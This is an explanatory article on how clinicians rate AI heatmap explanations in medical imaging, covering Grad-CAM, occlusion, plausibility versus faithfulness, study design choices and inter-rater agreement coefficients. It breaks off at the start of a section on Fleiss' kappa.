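# Clinicians' ratings of AI heatmap explanations: how they are collected, how far raters agree, and what the scores measure

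## Heatmap explanations and what a good one would do

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that shows how much each region of an image is estimated to have influenced a computer model's prediction. Researchers in medical imaging add heatmaps to models that read X-rays, scans and photographs of skin, mostly so that a clinician can check a prediction before acting on it. To judge a heatmap's quality, they often ask clinicians to score it on a short numeric scale. What that score measures depends on how the heatmap is produced and on what counts as a good one.

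### What the classifier puts out

An image classifier takes in pixel values and puts out one number for each possible label. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual design, in which layers filter the image for patterns and a last step turns the results into a probability for every class. Chest X-ray classifiers need a small change because a patient can have several findings at once. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks that give 14 raw scores per radiograph, one each for findings such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. A formula converts each score separately into a probability, and the system flags the finding if the probability exceeds a threshold the researchers set beforehand.

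The model's whole output for one finding might be "pneumothorax, 0.81, flagged", which doesn't show which part of the image produced the 0.81. An attribution method is a separate algorithm, run on the trained network, that is meant to identify that part. It works on one label at a time, so a single radiograph can have 14 different heatmaps, one for each label.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that appears most often in this literature, which uses the network's internal values. Deep in a convolutional network, the image is represented as a set of small grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image. The network that Chapagai and colleagues trained has 1,024 feature maps at its last stage, each 10 cells by 10.

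Grad-CAM starts from the raw score for the chosen label and computes its gradient: how much the score would rise if the value in one cell of one feature map went up slightly. It averages these gradients over all the cells of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight. It then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them up cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

H(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

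Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), wₖ is the weight of that map, and Σₖ means "add up over all the maps". In a toy network with two feature maps weighted 0.5 and −1, a cell where the maps have values 4 and 1 gets (0.5 × 4) − (1 × 1) = 1. A cell with values 2 and 3 gets (0.5 × 2) − (1 × 3) = −2, which becomes 0. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it in.

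The heatmap is coarser than it looks. On a radiograph 320 pixels wide, a 10 by 10 grid has one value for each block of 32 by 32 pixels, and interpolation produces the smooth outline of the coloured blob. The heatmap also leaves out evidence against the label, because the last step discards negative totals. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because negative regions probably belong to other labels, and because the method located objects less well without it.

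Some networks average their last feature maps and pass the result through one linear layer. In these networks, before negative values are set to zero, the values in the Grad-CAM grid add up exactly to the raw score minus a fixed offset, apart from a constant factor. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a heatmap distributes the score over the image and is not independent evidence about the decision.

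### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph, ran the classifier again at every position, and recorded the probability of the correct label each time. Where covering a region makes the probability fall, the region mattered:

D(r) = p(image) − p(image with region r covered)

If the probability of pneumothorax is 0.81 for the whole radiograph and 0.35 with the top of the left lung covered, that region's score is 0.46, the drop in probability. In a test on a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, when a square hid the dog's face but left the ball in view, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

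Occlusion is easy to understand but slow to compute. A 32-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 pixels over a 320-pixel image has 1,369 positions, and the network must run once for each, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Someone also has to choose the size and shade of the square. Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If a patient has fluid around both lungs, hiding one side may barely change the probability because the other side is enough to keep it high. The heatmap may then stay pale on both sides even though the network responded to both.

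### Different methods, different heatmaps

Grad-CAM and occlusion both produce a coloured overlay that viewers read in the same way, but the overlays often differ. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two methods on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 means that both rank the regions in the same order and 0 means no relation. They counted this low correlation as a success because they used occlusion as the reference and the competing methods matched it less closely (0.168 to 0.220).

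Results for chest X-rays are similar. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, applied Grad-CAM and two methods that alter parts of the image, LIME and SHAP, to the same classifier. They compared the pixels that each method ranked highest and found consistently low overlap. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) reports that for atelectasis (the collapse of part of a lung), gradient methods marked wider areas than LIME and occlusion did.

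The choice of heatmap method can reverse a conclusion about the model. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much each network's heatmaps from before the final phase of training overlapped with those from after it, using 2,430 chest X-rays that every network had classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the InceptionV3 network had the most stable heatmaps (an overlap of 0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, DenseNet201's heatmaps were more stable than InceptionV3's (0.69 against 0.64).

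None of this proves that any one method is broken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. Grad-CAM reflects how the score responds to small changes in internal values, while occlusion reflects how it responds to removing a whole patch of the image. But a person with two heatmaps for one prediction still has to decide how to interpret them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into this situation in their daily work.

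### Plausible, faithful, useful

A heatmap can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish the two in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about models that process language, but the distinction also applies to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a heatmap means how well it matches what a person expects to matter in the image. Faithfulness, which some medical papers call truthfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg think it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also want researchers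 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation loses something by simplifying the model.

A heatmap is useful if seeing it improves the reader's decisions, including the decision to reject a wrong prediction. A heatmap can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

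Feeling helped by a heatmap is different from making better decisions with it. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), radiologists looked for a pneumothorax first with the model's prediction alone and then with a heatmap added, and they also judged whether the heatmap was useful. Only comparing their diagnoses with and without the heatmap could show whether it improved their decisions.

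Pneumothorax is another case where all three properties do not coincide. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" also show a tube, and a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) tested for this using the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it. The AUC was 0.85 when the pneumothorax images contained drains and 0.77 when they did not. The gap varies between models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a model trained on both images and reports, but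 notes that some of the drain labels were wrong.

Suppose a patient's lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place. The classifier responds to the drain and wrongly reports a pneumothorax. The four heatmaps below are invented, but an attribution method could produce any of them.

| What the heatmap marks | Plausible? | Faithful? | Useful here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drain, sharply | No: a radiologist expects the edge of the lung | Yes | Yes: the reader sees the error and rejects the prediction |
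| The edge of the lung | Yes | No | No: it supports a wrong answer |
| A broad patch over drain and lung edge | Yes | Roughly | No: the reader takes it for the lung edge |
| The patient's shoulder | No | No | Yes, by luck: the reader stops trusting the prediction |

The broad patch is probably the most realistic of these, because a Grad-CAM grid is coarse. In the table, the more plausible heatmaps are less useful, but only because the prediction is wrong. If the pneumothorax had been real, the heatmap on the lung edge would have supported a correct answer, and the one on the shoulder might have led the reader to reject it.

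Clinicians therefore need heatmaps that look reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when it is wrong. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, call this informative plausibility. Heatmaps are not guaranteed to have it. Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and checked whether that separated correct flags from false ones. At the hospital that supplied the training images, the separation was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. No clinicians took part, and the measure is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgment, since a heatmap can concentrate on the chest and still look wrong to an expert.

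### Why researchers ask clinicians

Researchers can check a classifier's prediction against a diagnosis, but they have no correct answer to check a heatmap against. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) explain that a correct answer would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, and people want an explanation because they lack that knowledge. A radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, regardless of what the network used, and Jin and colleagues warn against treating such outlines as the ground truth for an explanation. The heatmap of the drain would fail a comparison with the outline, even though it is sharp and faithful.

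Researchers have partial substitutes, such as deleting the marked regions to see whether the prediction changes, but they have not settled on one. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and just one in five tested the method with users.

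Asking a clinician is a clear step up from that. Clinicians are the heatmap's intended users, and they already judge how it looks in practice. Jin and colleagues, who ran a study with 30 neurosurgeons, describe physicians weighing how reasonable a heatmap seems when they decide whether to accept the model's suggestion. Dembinsky and colleagues regard evaluation with people as the gold standard for determining whether explanations help people.

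A clinician who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the model relied on the wrong evidence or the attribution method misrepresented a sound model. Nauta and colleagues report a worry that users favour simple explanations close to what they expect over ones that better match the network's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge at all whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

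Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist with more than ten years' experience score heatmaps for 60 chest X-rays, 40 with lung cancer and 20 healthy, from 0 (fully clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully clinically relevant). Most of the Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP heatmaps got a 0. Each score is a quality rating, a number that a person gives a heatmap in answer to a set question. A 0 might mean that the heatmap looked wrong to this radiologist, that it misrepresented the classifier, or that it would not have helped anyone read the scan. We cannot tell from the scores alone which of these properties, if any, a quality rating measures.

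## How clinicians' ratings are collected

A clinician's score for a heatmap depends partly on the heatmap and partly on which cases the researchers use, how they draw the overlay, what they ask and whom they ask. Most of these decisions can change the score even when the model and the attribution method stay the same.

*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because it describes most of the study's decisions. The researchers trained three networks to sort photographs of single blood cells into nine types, including the immature cells, or blasts, that appear in leukaemia. Three haematopathologists, doctors who diagnose blood diseases from cells and tissue, then rated Grad-CAM heatmaps for 150 of the photographs.

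### Choosing the cases

The three networks together classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so a simple random sample of 150 would have contained one or two wrong predictions. Mehmood and colleagues sampled by cell type and by whether the prediction was correct, and got 15 wrong predictions.

The share of wrong predictions can change the average rating considerably. Suppose clinicians give a mean rating of 4.4 to heatmaps for correct predictions and 2.4 to heatmaps for wrong ones. The overall mean is 4.38 if 1% of the predictions are wrong, 4.2 if 10% are, and 3.4 if half are. In some studies, half the predictions are wrong. For example, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022), a smaller study than the one with 30 neurosurgeons, used one brain scan that the model had classified correctly and one it had misclassified.

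Ratings also depend on how difficult the images are. In the blood-cell study, 92% to 94% of the ratings for basophils, eosinophils and neutrophils, which are easy to recognise, were 4 or 5, compared with 80% for blasts. A sample with more blasts would probably have had a lower mean. Photographs of single cells also make it easier for a heatmap to highlight the right area. On average, 95.1% of the heatmap's weight fell inside the outline of the cell, but a chest X-ray has many more wrong places to highlight.

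One remedy is to report correct and wrong predictions separately. Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* for models that are less accurate or make systematic errors on particular diseases. In *RadPRISM* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, readers marked each prediction as correct or incorrect, then separately marked the heatmap as correct, partially correct or incorrect. In one dataset, they judged 21% of the predictions about feeding tubes wrong, compared with 3% of those about central venous lines. Having both marks lets researchers distinguish a low score for the feeding-tube heatmaps from the model's errors about feeding tubes.

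### Drawing the heatmap

Before anyone sees a heatmap, software has to turn its raw numbers into colours. A common first step, and the one that Maliagkani and colleagues used, is min–max normalisation:

h′ = (h − min) / (max − min)

Here h is a raw value in a heatmap, and min and max are that heatmap's lowest and highest raw values. Every heatmap then runs from 0 to 1 and uses the full range of colours. A heatmap with raw values from 0 to 0.02 looks as vivid as one with values from 0 to 0.9, so the clinician cannot see that every region in the first mattered little.

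A single extreme value causes the opposite problem. If one cell of the grid has the value 10 and the others lie between 0 and 1, normalisation squeezes the others below 0.1 and most of the heatmap looks blank. Jin and colleagues avoided this by capping the top 1% of values before rescaling the rest. They also blurred the result to make it look smoother, which may affect ratings. Maliagkani and colleagues suspect that clinicians find smoother heatmaps more convincing even when nobody knows how well they reflect the model's reasoning.

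The pathologists in the blood-cell study scored heatmaps made by averaging the heatmaps of three networks, rather than the heatmap of any one network. The three networks' heatmaps were fairly similar, with a mean overlap of 0.71. Overlap is the area two heatmaps share divided by the total area they cover.

The researchers also choose which values get the strongest colours. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Classification of Lymph Node Metastases* normally used a colour scale from −1 to 1, but for one image it also tried limits from ±0.001 to ±0.8, and different regions stood out as the limits changed. A region with a weight of 0.05 is barely tinted when the scale ends at 1 and fully coloured when it ends at 0.05. The paper suggests that pathologists could adjust the limits for each image, which seems sensible in a clinic. In a rating study, though, raters who chose different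 limits would be scoring different pictures of the same heatmap.

A cutoff that hides low values can have a similar effect. In the blood-cell study, raters complained of background noise, meaning faint colour in areas of no diagnostic interest, in 5.3% of the 450 written comments, and said the heatmap was sometimes too diffuse in 8.4%. A higher cutoff would have removed much of the faint colour and probably prevented some of the complaints.

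### Putting it on the screen

Raters need to know what a heatmap's colours mean. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a study of mammograms, used heatmaps that a senior radiologist had drawn by hand, with red for a high probability of malignant tissue, yellow for a low probability and green where none was expected. In a Grad-CAM heatmap, red marks whatever raised the model's score, which may be a chest drain. A clinician who reads red as "disease here" may therefore give a low rating to a heatmap that accurately shows what the model used.

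Confusion of this kind may explain comments in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), in which seven radiologists assessed five heatmaps for a muscle disease. Several objected to the colour scale or to highlighting outside the region of interest, and one had expected the red area to be more symmetrical. Yet they were mostly neutral when asked whether the heatmaps had enough detail and whether they were satisfied overall, so their scores alone would not have shown most of these objections.

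The overlay can also hide the feature it is meant to highlight. Two dermatologists who advised on *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that rainbow-coloured heatmaps hid the skin lesion, and they had to keep switching between the heatmap and the original image. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to turn the heatmap on and off, and one asked for it at the same size as the original film. Raters who can't see the image under the colours may give a low score because of how the heatmap is displayed.

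Other information given to raters may also affect their scores. Mehmood and colleagues showed raters the original photograph, the heatmap, the predicted cell type and the model's confidence, but not the true cell type. A heatmap next to "neutrophil, 99%" might well get a higher score than the same heatmap next to "neutrophil, 55%". Jin and colleagues told their neurosurgeons how well the model had performed on test data before the rating began, which could have a similar effect.

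### Wording the question

The three haematopathologists scored every heatmap on five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement about the heatmap | Mean (standard deviation) | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It focuses on diagnostically relevant parts of the cell | 4.3 (0.6) | 86% | 2% |
| The highlighted regions are clinically meaningful | 4.1 (0.7) | 82% | 4% |
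| It is useful overall in clinical work | 4.0 (0.7) | 78% | 5% |
| It increases my trust in the prediction | 3.8 (0.8) | 68% | 8% |
| It gives enough information for a diagnosis | 3.6 (0.9) | 62% | 12% |

The same people scored the same heatmaps on all five statements, so the 0.7 gap between the highest mean (4.3, for relevance) and the lowest (3.6, for sufficiency) comes from what each statement asked. A study that used only one of these statements could have reported either score. The low score for sufficiency is unsurprising, since even an ideal heatmap shows where to look but not what is there.

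Other researchers asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons how closely a heatmap matched their clinical judgement, and Maliagkani and colleagues asked how consistent a heatmap was with the AI model's diagnosis. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018), in *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, asked doctors how satisfactory they found an explanation. These questions differ, but they will often get similar answers when the model is right.

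They lead to different scores when the model is wrong. For example, a patient might have pneumonia at the bottom of the right lung and a heart of normal size, but the classifier misses the pneumonia and reports an enlarged heart. One attribution method marks the heart and another marks the pneumonia. The table shows the scores a careful clinician might give.

| The question asks about | Example | Heatmap on the heart | Heatmap on the pneumonia |
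|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the clinician's own judgement | Jin and colleagues | Low: the heart is normal | High: it marks the disease |
| Agreement with the model's diagnosis | Maliagkani and colleagues | High: an enlarged heart would show there | Low: pneumonia says nothing about heart size |
| Clinical significance | Mehmood and colleagues | Low, or high if the rater is thinking about heart size | High |
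| Satisfaction | Gale and colleagues | Hard to predict: a clear explanation of a wrong answer | Probably low: it doesn't explain the answer given |
| Sufficiency for diagnosis | Mehmood and colleagues | Low: it points away from the disease | Middling: it shows where, but not what |

Clinicians would rate the method that marked the pneumonia higher if asked about clinical judgement, but the one that marked the heart higher if asked about the model's diagnosis.

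Asking only whether clinicians agree with a heatmap leaves them to decide what to judge. *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* recorded whether radiographers who interpret X-rays agreed with the model's heatmap. They disagreed 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2% of the time. A radiographer could disagree because the heatmap highlighted the wrong area, or because it highlighted the right area for a diagnosis the radiographer rejected.

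There is no standard wording for the rating questions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and describes a lack of consensus on which properties of an explanation to measure and how to define them.

The order of the steps can matter as much as the wording of the questions. Mehmood and colleagues also asked their pathologists to picture the regions they would have looked at themselves and to estimate how far these overlapped with the heatmap. In 74.7% of cases the estimate was above 0.7. An overlap of 0.7 is hard to judge by eye (two identical squares fall below it if one shifts sideways by about 18% of its width), and the pathologists had already seen the heatmap when they pictured their own regions, so its influence may explain some of the agreement. Having them outline their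 regions before seeing the heatmap would have been safer.

### The scale and its labels

Most studies use a Likert scale, a row of numbered steps with a label at each end. The wording of the labels affects the scores. Gale and colleagues used a 10-point scale where 1 meant a completely unsatisfactory explanation and 10 a perfect one. Many doctors would "strongly agree" that a heatmap marks the relevant region but still hesitate to call it perfect.

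In an early study, Gale and colleagues had five doctors with three to seven years' experience after graduation score explanations for a model that detected hip fractures in pelvic X-rays. They trained a second network to write a sentence about each fracture, giving its location and details such as how far the broken parts had moved apart. They chose 30 X-rays, ten each with mild, moderate and severe displacement, and prepared three explanations for each: a heatmap, a sentence, and both together. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many slightly altered copies of an image. The researchers asked the doctors to assume that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source.

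| Explanation | Mean score out of 10 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap alone | 4.4 | 2–6 |
| Sentence alone | 7.0 | 6–8 |
| Heatmap and sentence | 8.8 | 8–9 |

The score doubled when the same heatmaps were shown with a generated sentence. The simplest explanation is that doctors like to be told what they are looking at. A radiologist checked 200 of the sentences and found that 90% described the fracture's location appropriately and 98% its character. A heatmap cannot describe a fracture at all. The score of 4.4 for heatmaps alone may therefore reflect how little any heatmap offers compared with a written description, more than the quality of these particular heatmaps. The doctors might have rated them higher if they had never seen the sentences.

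Two other choices could have affected the scores. Every X-ray in the set showed a real fracture, so no doctor had to judge the explanation of a false alarm. Also, a doctor told to distrust the source of an explanation will probably want more from it than one told that the model performs as well as a radiologist, which Gale and colleagues say theirs did.

It isn't clear how many scores went into each mean. The doctors scored "each type of explanation", which could mean one score per type or one per X-ray. The narrow ranges suggest one per type. In that case, each mean is the average of five scores, and a mean of 8.8 with a range of 8 to 9 can only come from four 9s and an 8. The scale is arbitrary, according to the paper.

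Scores on different scales need to be converted to a common range before they are compared. A 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10 is 38% of the way up, or (4.4 − 1) / (10 − 1), rather than 44%, because the scale starts at 1. A 4.0 is 75% of the way up a scale from 1 to 5, but it is the maximum on the 0-to-4 scale of Maliagkani and colleagues. This conversion does not correct for differences in how the scales label their points.

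An alternative to numerical scores is to ask clinicians which of two images is better. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review of image quality rather than explanations, cites a study in which seven radiologists ranked pairs of artificially degraded scans and two of them also gave Likert scores. Agreement was 70.4% for the rankings and 25% for the scores. This gap overstates the advantage of ranking, because two people choosing at random agree half the time when there are two images, but much less often on a scale with several steps. Ranking also can't show that both heatmaps are bad.

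### Choosing the raters

Rating studies are usually small, and researchers often recruit whichever clinicians they can reach. Jin and colleagues recruited six neurosurgeons, five of them still in training, through their clinical collaborators and by word of mouth in a local hospital. They report the attitudes of five of the six toward AI in medicine, and four were positive. Raters who like AI or know the model's developers may score generously.

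Researchers can guard against some of this. Maliagkani and colleagues, who were testing their own heatmap method, did not tell their panel of ophthalmologists that the form included a new method. An earlier round, in which they cut 12 candidate methods to three, was less protected because one of its two raters was an AI specialist from the research team.

Ratings can also depend on what the raters know about the case. In *Anatomy-Grounded Weakly Supervised Prompt Tuning for Chest X-ray Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two radiologists scored heatmaps on a 5-point scale without seeing the boxes that other experts had drawn around the disease. If they had seen the boxes, they might have scored only how well the colour filled them. Their mean scores were 3.27 and 3.22, but two raters can have the same mean and disagree about every image. If one scores two images 5 and 1 and the other scores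 them 1 and 5, both average 3.

### Sharing out the images

Mehmood and colleagues gave each of three haematopathologists a different set of 50 images. The work took each pathologist four to six hours, and the researchers preferred to cover 150 images rather than get three opinions on each of 50. They acknowledge that they can't calculate how far the pathologists agreed, because no two scored the same heatmap.

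It also mixes up the raters with the images. Rater severity is a person's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. As a rough approximation:

mean score from rater A = mean quality of A's images − severity of A

Suppose A's scores average 4.6 and B's average 4.0. A may be more lenient or may have had better heatmaps, and the scores alone don't show which. Assigning the images at random would help, because two random sets of 50 should be similar in quality, so a gap as large as 0.6 would suggest a difference between the raters. But the study reports only the pooled scores of all three raters, and even random assignment would not show whether A and B would have rated the same heatmaps as good.

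All three pathologists could have scored the same 20 images and 30 more of their own, and each would still have scored 50. The study would have covered 110 different images instead of 150, but 20 of them would have had three scores to compare.

### Summarising the scores

Finally, researchers reduce the scores to a few numbers. Mehmood and colleagues set 3.5 in advance as the lowest acceptable mean, and all five of their statements met it. The statements about trust and sufficiency would have missed a threshold of 4.0.

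The choice of statistic also matters. If every rater gives a 4, the mean is 4 and 100% of the scores are favourable (4 or 5). If half give a 5 and half a 3, the mean is still 4 but only 50% are favourable. A mean also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as that from 4 to 5, which nobody has established for these scales. For this reason, Maliagkani and colleagues treated their scores as ordered categories and reported medians and the share of favourable scores alongside the means.

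Pooling the ratings for correct and wrong predictions can hide how clinicians rate the heatmaps for wrong ones, which matter most. The blood-cell study gives only a pooled mean for each statement, but its percentages allow a rough check. Only three of the 150 relevance scores (2%) were a 1 or a 2. Since 15 predictions were wrong, at least 12 of their heatmaps must have scored 3 or better, so most of them did not look clearly wrong to the pathologist.

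The study's figures on trust contradict each other, so they do not show whether the heatmaps helped to expose those errors. After the scoring, the pathologists learned the true cell type and said whether the heatmap had changed their trust in the prediction. Across all 150 images, they reported more trust for 130, no change for 18 and slightly less for two. But the paper also reports that trust went down in nine cases among the 15 wrong predictions alone.

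## How agreement between raters is calculated

When several clinicians have scored the same heatmaps, researchers usually report an agreement coefficient, a number that is 1 when the raters give identical scores and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Several coefficients are in common use, and the choice between them can change the rating of agreement in one dataset from poor to almost perfect, according to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. They worry that researchers could choose the one that gives the highest value.

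In the invented example below, three clinicians, A, B and C, each score four heatmaps from 0 to 10.

| Heatmap | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Clinician A is the most lenient, and all three clinicians give heatmap 3 their lowest score. The largest disagreement is on heatmap 1, where A's and C's scores are 4 points apart.

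### The parts of a rating

Each score is the sum of four parts:

rating = grand mean + heatmap effect − rater severity + remainder

The grand mean is the average of all twelve scores, 5.5. The heatmap effect is how far a heatmap's own mean lies above or below the grand mean, +0.5 for heatmap 1 and −2.5 for heatmap 3. Rater severity is how far a rater's average falls below the grand mean. C has a severity of 1, and A, who is lenient, has a severity of −1.5. The remainder is whatever the other parts don't explain. C's score of 4 for heatmap 1 breaks down as 5.5 + 0.5 − 1 − 1. The score is two points below the heatmap's mean of 6. C's general severity accounts for one of those points, and something particular to C and this heatmap accounts for the other.

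Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, apply the same breakdown to medical measurements of all kinds and call the rater's part "bias". They point out that adding the same amount to every rater's bias leaves the coefficient unchanged. If all three clinicians overrated every heatmap by 2 points, the grand mean would rise by 2 but their measured agreement would stay the same. Jin and colleagues warn that people's judgements of plausibility are usually subjective and open to bias, but a coefficient can reveal only the biases that raters don't share.

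The remainder combines C's particular view of heatmap 1 with chance variation in C's scoring. C may think, for example, that the heatmap colours the correct lung but misses the edge that matters, and would give it a 4 again next month. Or C may have been tired and would give it a 6 the second time. Separating the two requires each rater to score each heatmap more than once, as ten Hove and colleagues explain.

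Suppose the clinicians scored all four heatmaps again after long enough to forget their first answers, and half of the scores stayed the same while half moved by one point. The average squared change is then 0.5. Inconsistency affects both the first and second scores, so half of that, 0.25, estimates the variance it adds to each. The variance of the remainder in this example is 0.67, so the other 0.42 would reflect stable differences of opinion. Inconsistency is noise, but a stable difference of opinion might mean that one clinician knows something the others don't.

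### ICC(2,1)

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the heatmaps. The version called ICC(2,1) is:

ICC(2,1) = V_H / (V_H + V_R + V_E)

V_H is the variance of the heatmap effects, V_R the variance of the raters' severities and V_E the variance of the remainders. The 2 in ICC(2,1) means that the same raters score every heatmap and are treated as a sample from a larger pool of possible raters. The 1 means that the coefficient applies to a single rater's score, whereas ICC(2,k) applies to the mean of k raters' scores.

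V_H is not simply the variance of the heatmaps' means, because the remainders also push those means apart. Statisticians correct for this by first calculating a "mean square" for each part:

- For the heatmaps, the squared effects add up to 9. Multiplying by the 3 raters and dividing by 3, which is one less than the number of heatmaps, gives 9.
- For the raters, the squared severities add up to 3.5. Multiplying by the 4 heatmaps and dividing by 2, one less than the number of raters, gives 7.
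- For the remainders, the squares add up to 4. Dividing by 6, the product of those two divisors, gives 0.67.

The last figure is V_E. Subtracting it from the other two removes the remainders' contribution, so V_H is (9 − 0.67) / 3 = 2.78 and V_R is (7 − 0.67) / 4 = 1.58. ICC(2,1) is therefore 2.78 / 5.03, or 0.55. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give the same calculation as a single formula, in which n is the number of heatmaps, k the number of raters and each MS a mean square:

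ICC(2,1) = (MS_H − MS_E) / (MS_H + (k − 1) MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

ICC(2,1) is lower when raters differ in severity. If one clinician always scored the heatmaps 2 points higher than another, their ICC(2,1) would be below 1. A related version, the consistency ICC, leaves V_R out of the denominator and would be 1 for these two clinicians. In the worked example it is 2.78 / 3.44, or 0.81. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both versions when raters differ in severity, because the gap between them shows how much of the disagreement is due to severity. In the worked example the gap is large, and most of the disagreement comes from A's leniency.

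Which version matters more depends on how the researchers use the scores. If every clinician scores two attribution methods on the same X-rays, a strict clinician gives both lower scores, so the methods can still be compared. If heatmaps have to reach a fixed pass mark, as in the blood-cell study, the result depends on which clinicians score them.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

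α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement we would expect if the ratings were unrelated to the items. The usual version for numeric scores, called interval alpha, measures disagreement as the squared gap between two scores. The three clinicians form three pairs for each heatmap, or 12 pairs in all. On heatmap 1 the gaps are 2, 2 and 4, with squares of 4, 4 and 16. D_o is the average squared gap over all 12 pairs, which is 4.5. To get D_e, we compare every score with every other, regardless of heatmap. This gives 66 pairs with an average squared gap of 8.18. Alpha is 1 − 4.5 / 8.18, or 0.45.

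Alpha does not depend on which rater gave which score. If A and C swapped their scores for heatmap 1, alpha would stay at 0.45, but ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.55 to 0.48 because A would no longer be so consistently lenient. Because alpha ignores the raters' identities, it can use any heatmap that has at least two scores, so researchers can calculate it even when clinicians have only some of their images in common. The ICC needs to be adapted for such designs, as ten Hove and colleagues do.

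Researchers can also change how alpha measures the gap between two scores. Nominal alpha treats any two different scores as equally far apart. Ordinal alpha uses the order of the scores and measures the gap between two of them by how many ratings lie between them. Krippendorff calculates nominal, ordinal and interval alpha for one set of ratings, in which four observers sorted 12 items into five numbered categories, and gets 0.743, 0.815 and 0.849. Most of those observers' ratings matched exactly. In the worked example, where exact matches are rare, the same three versions give −0.03, 0.36 and 0.45.

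### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa counts only identical ratings as agreement:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

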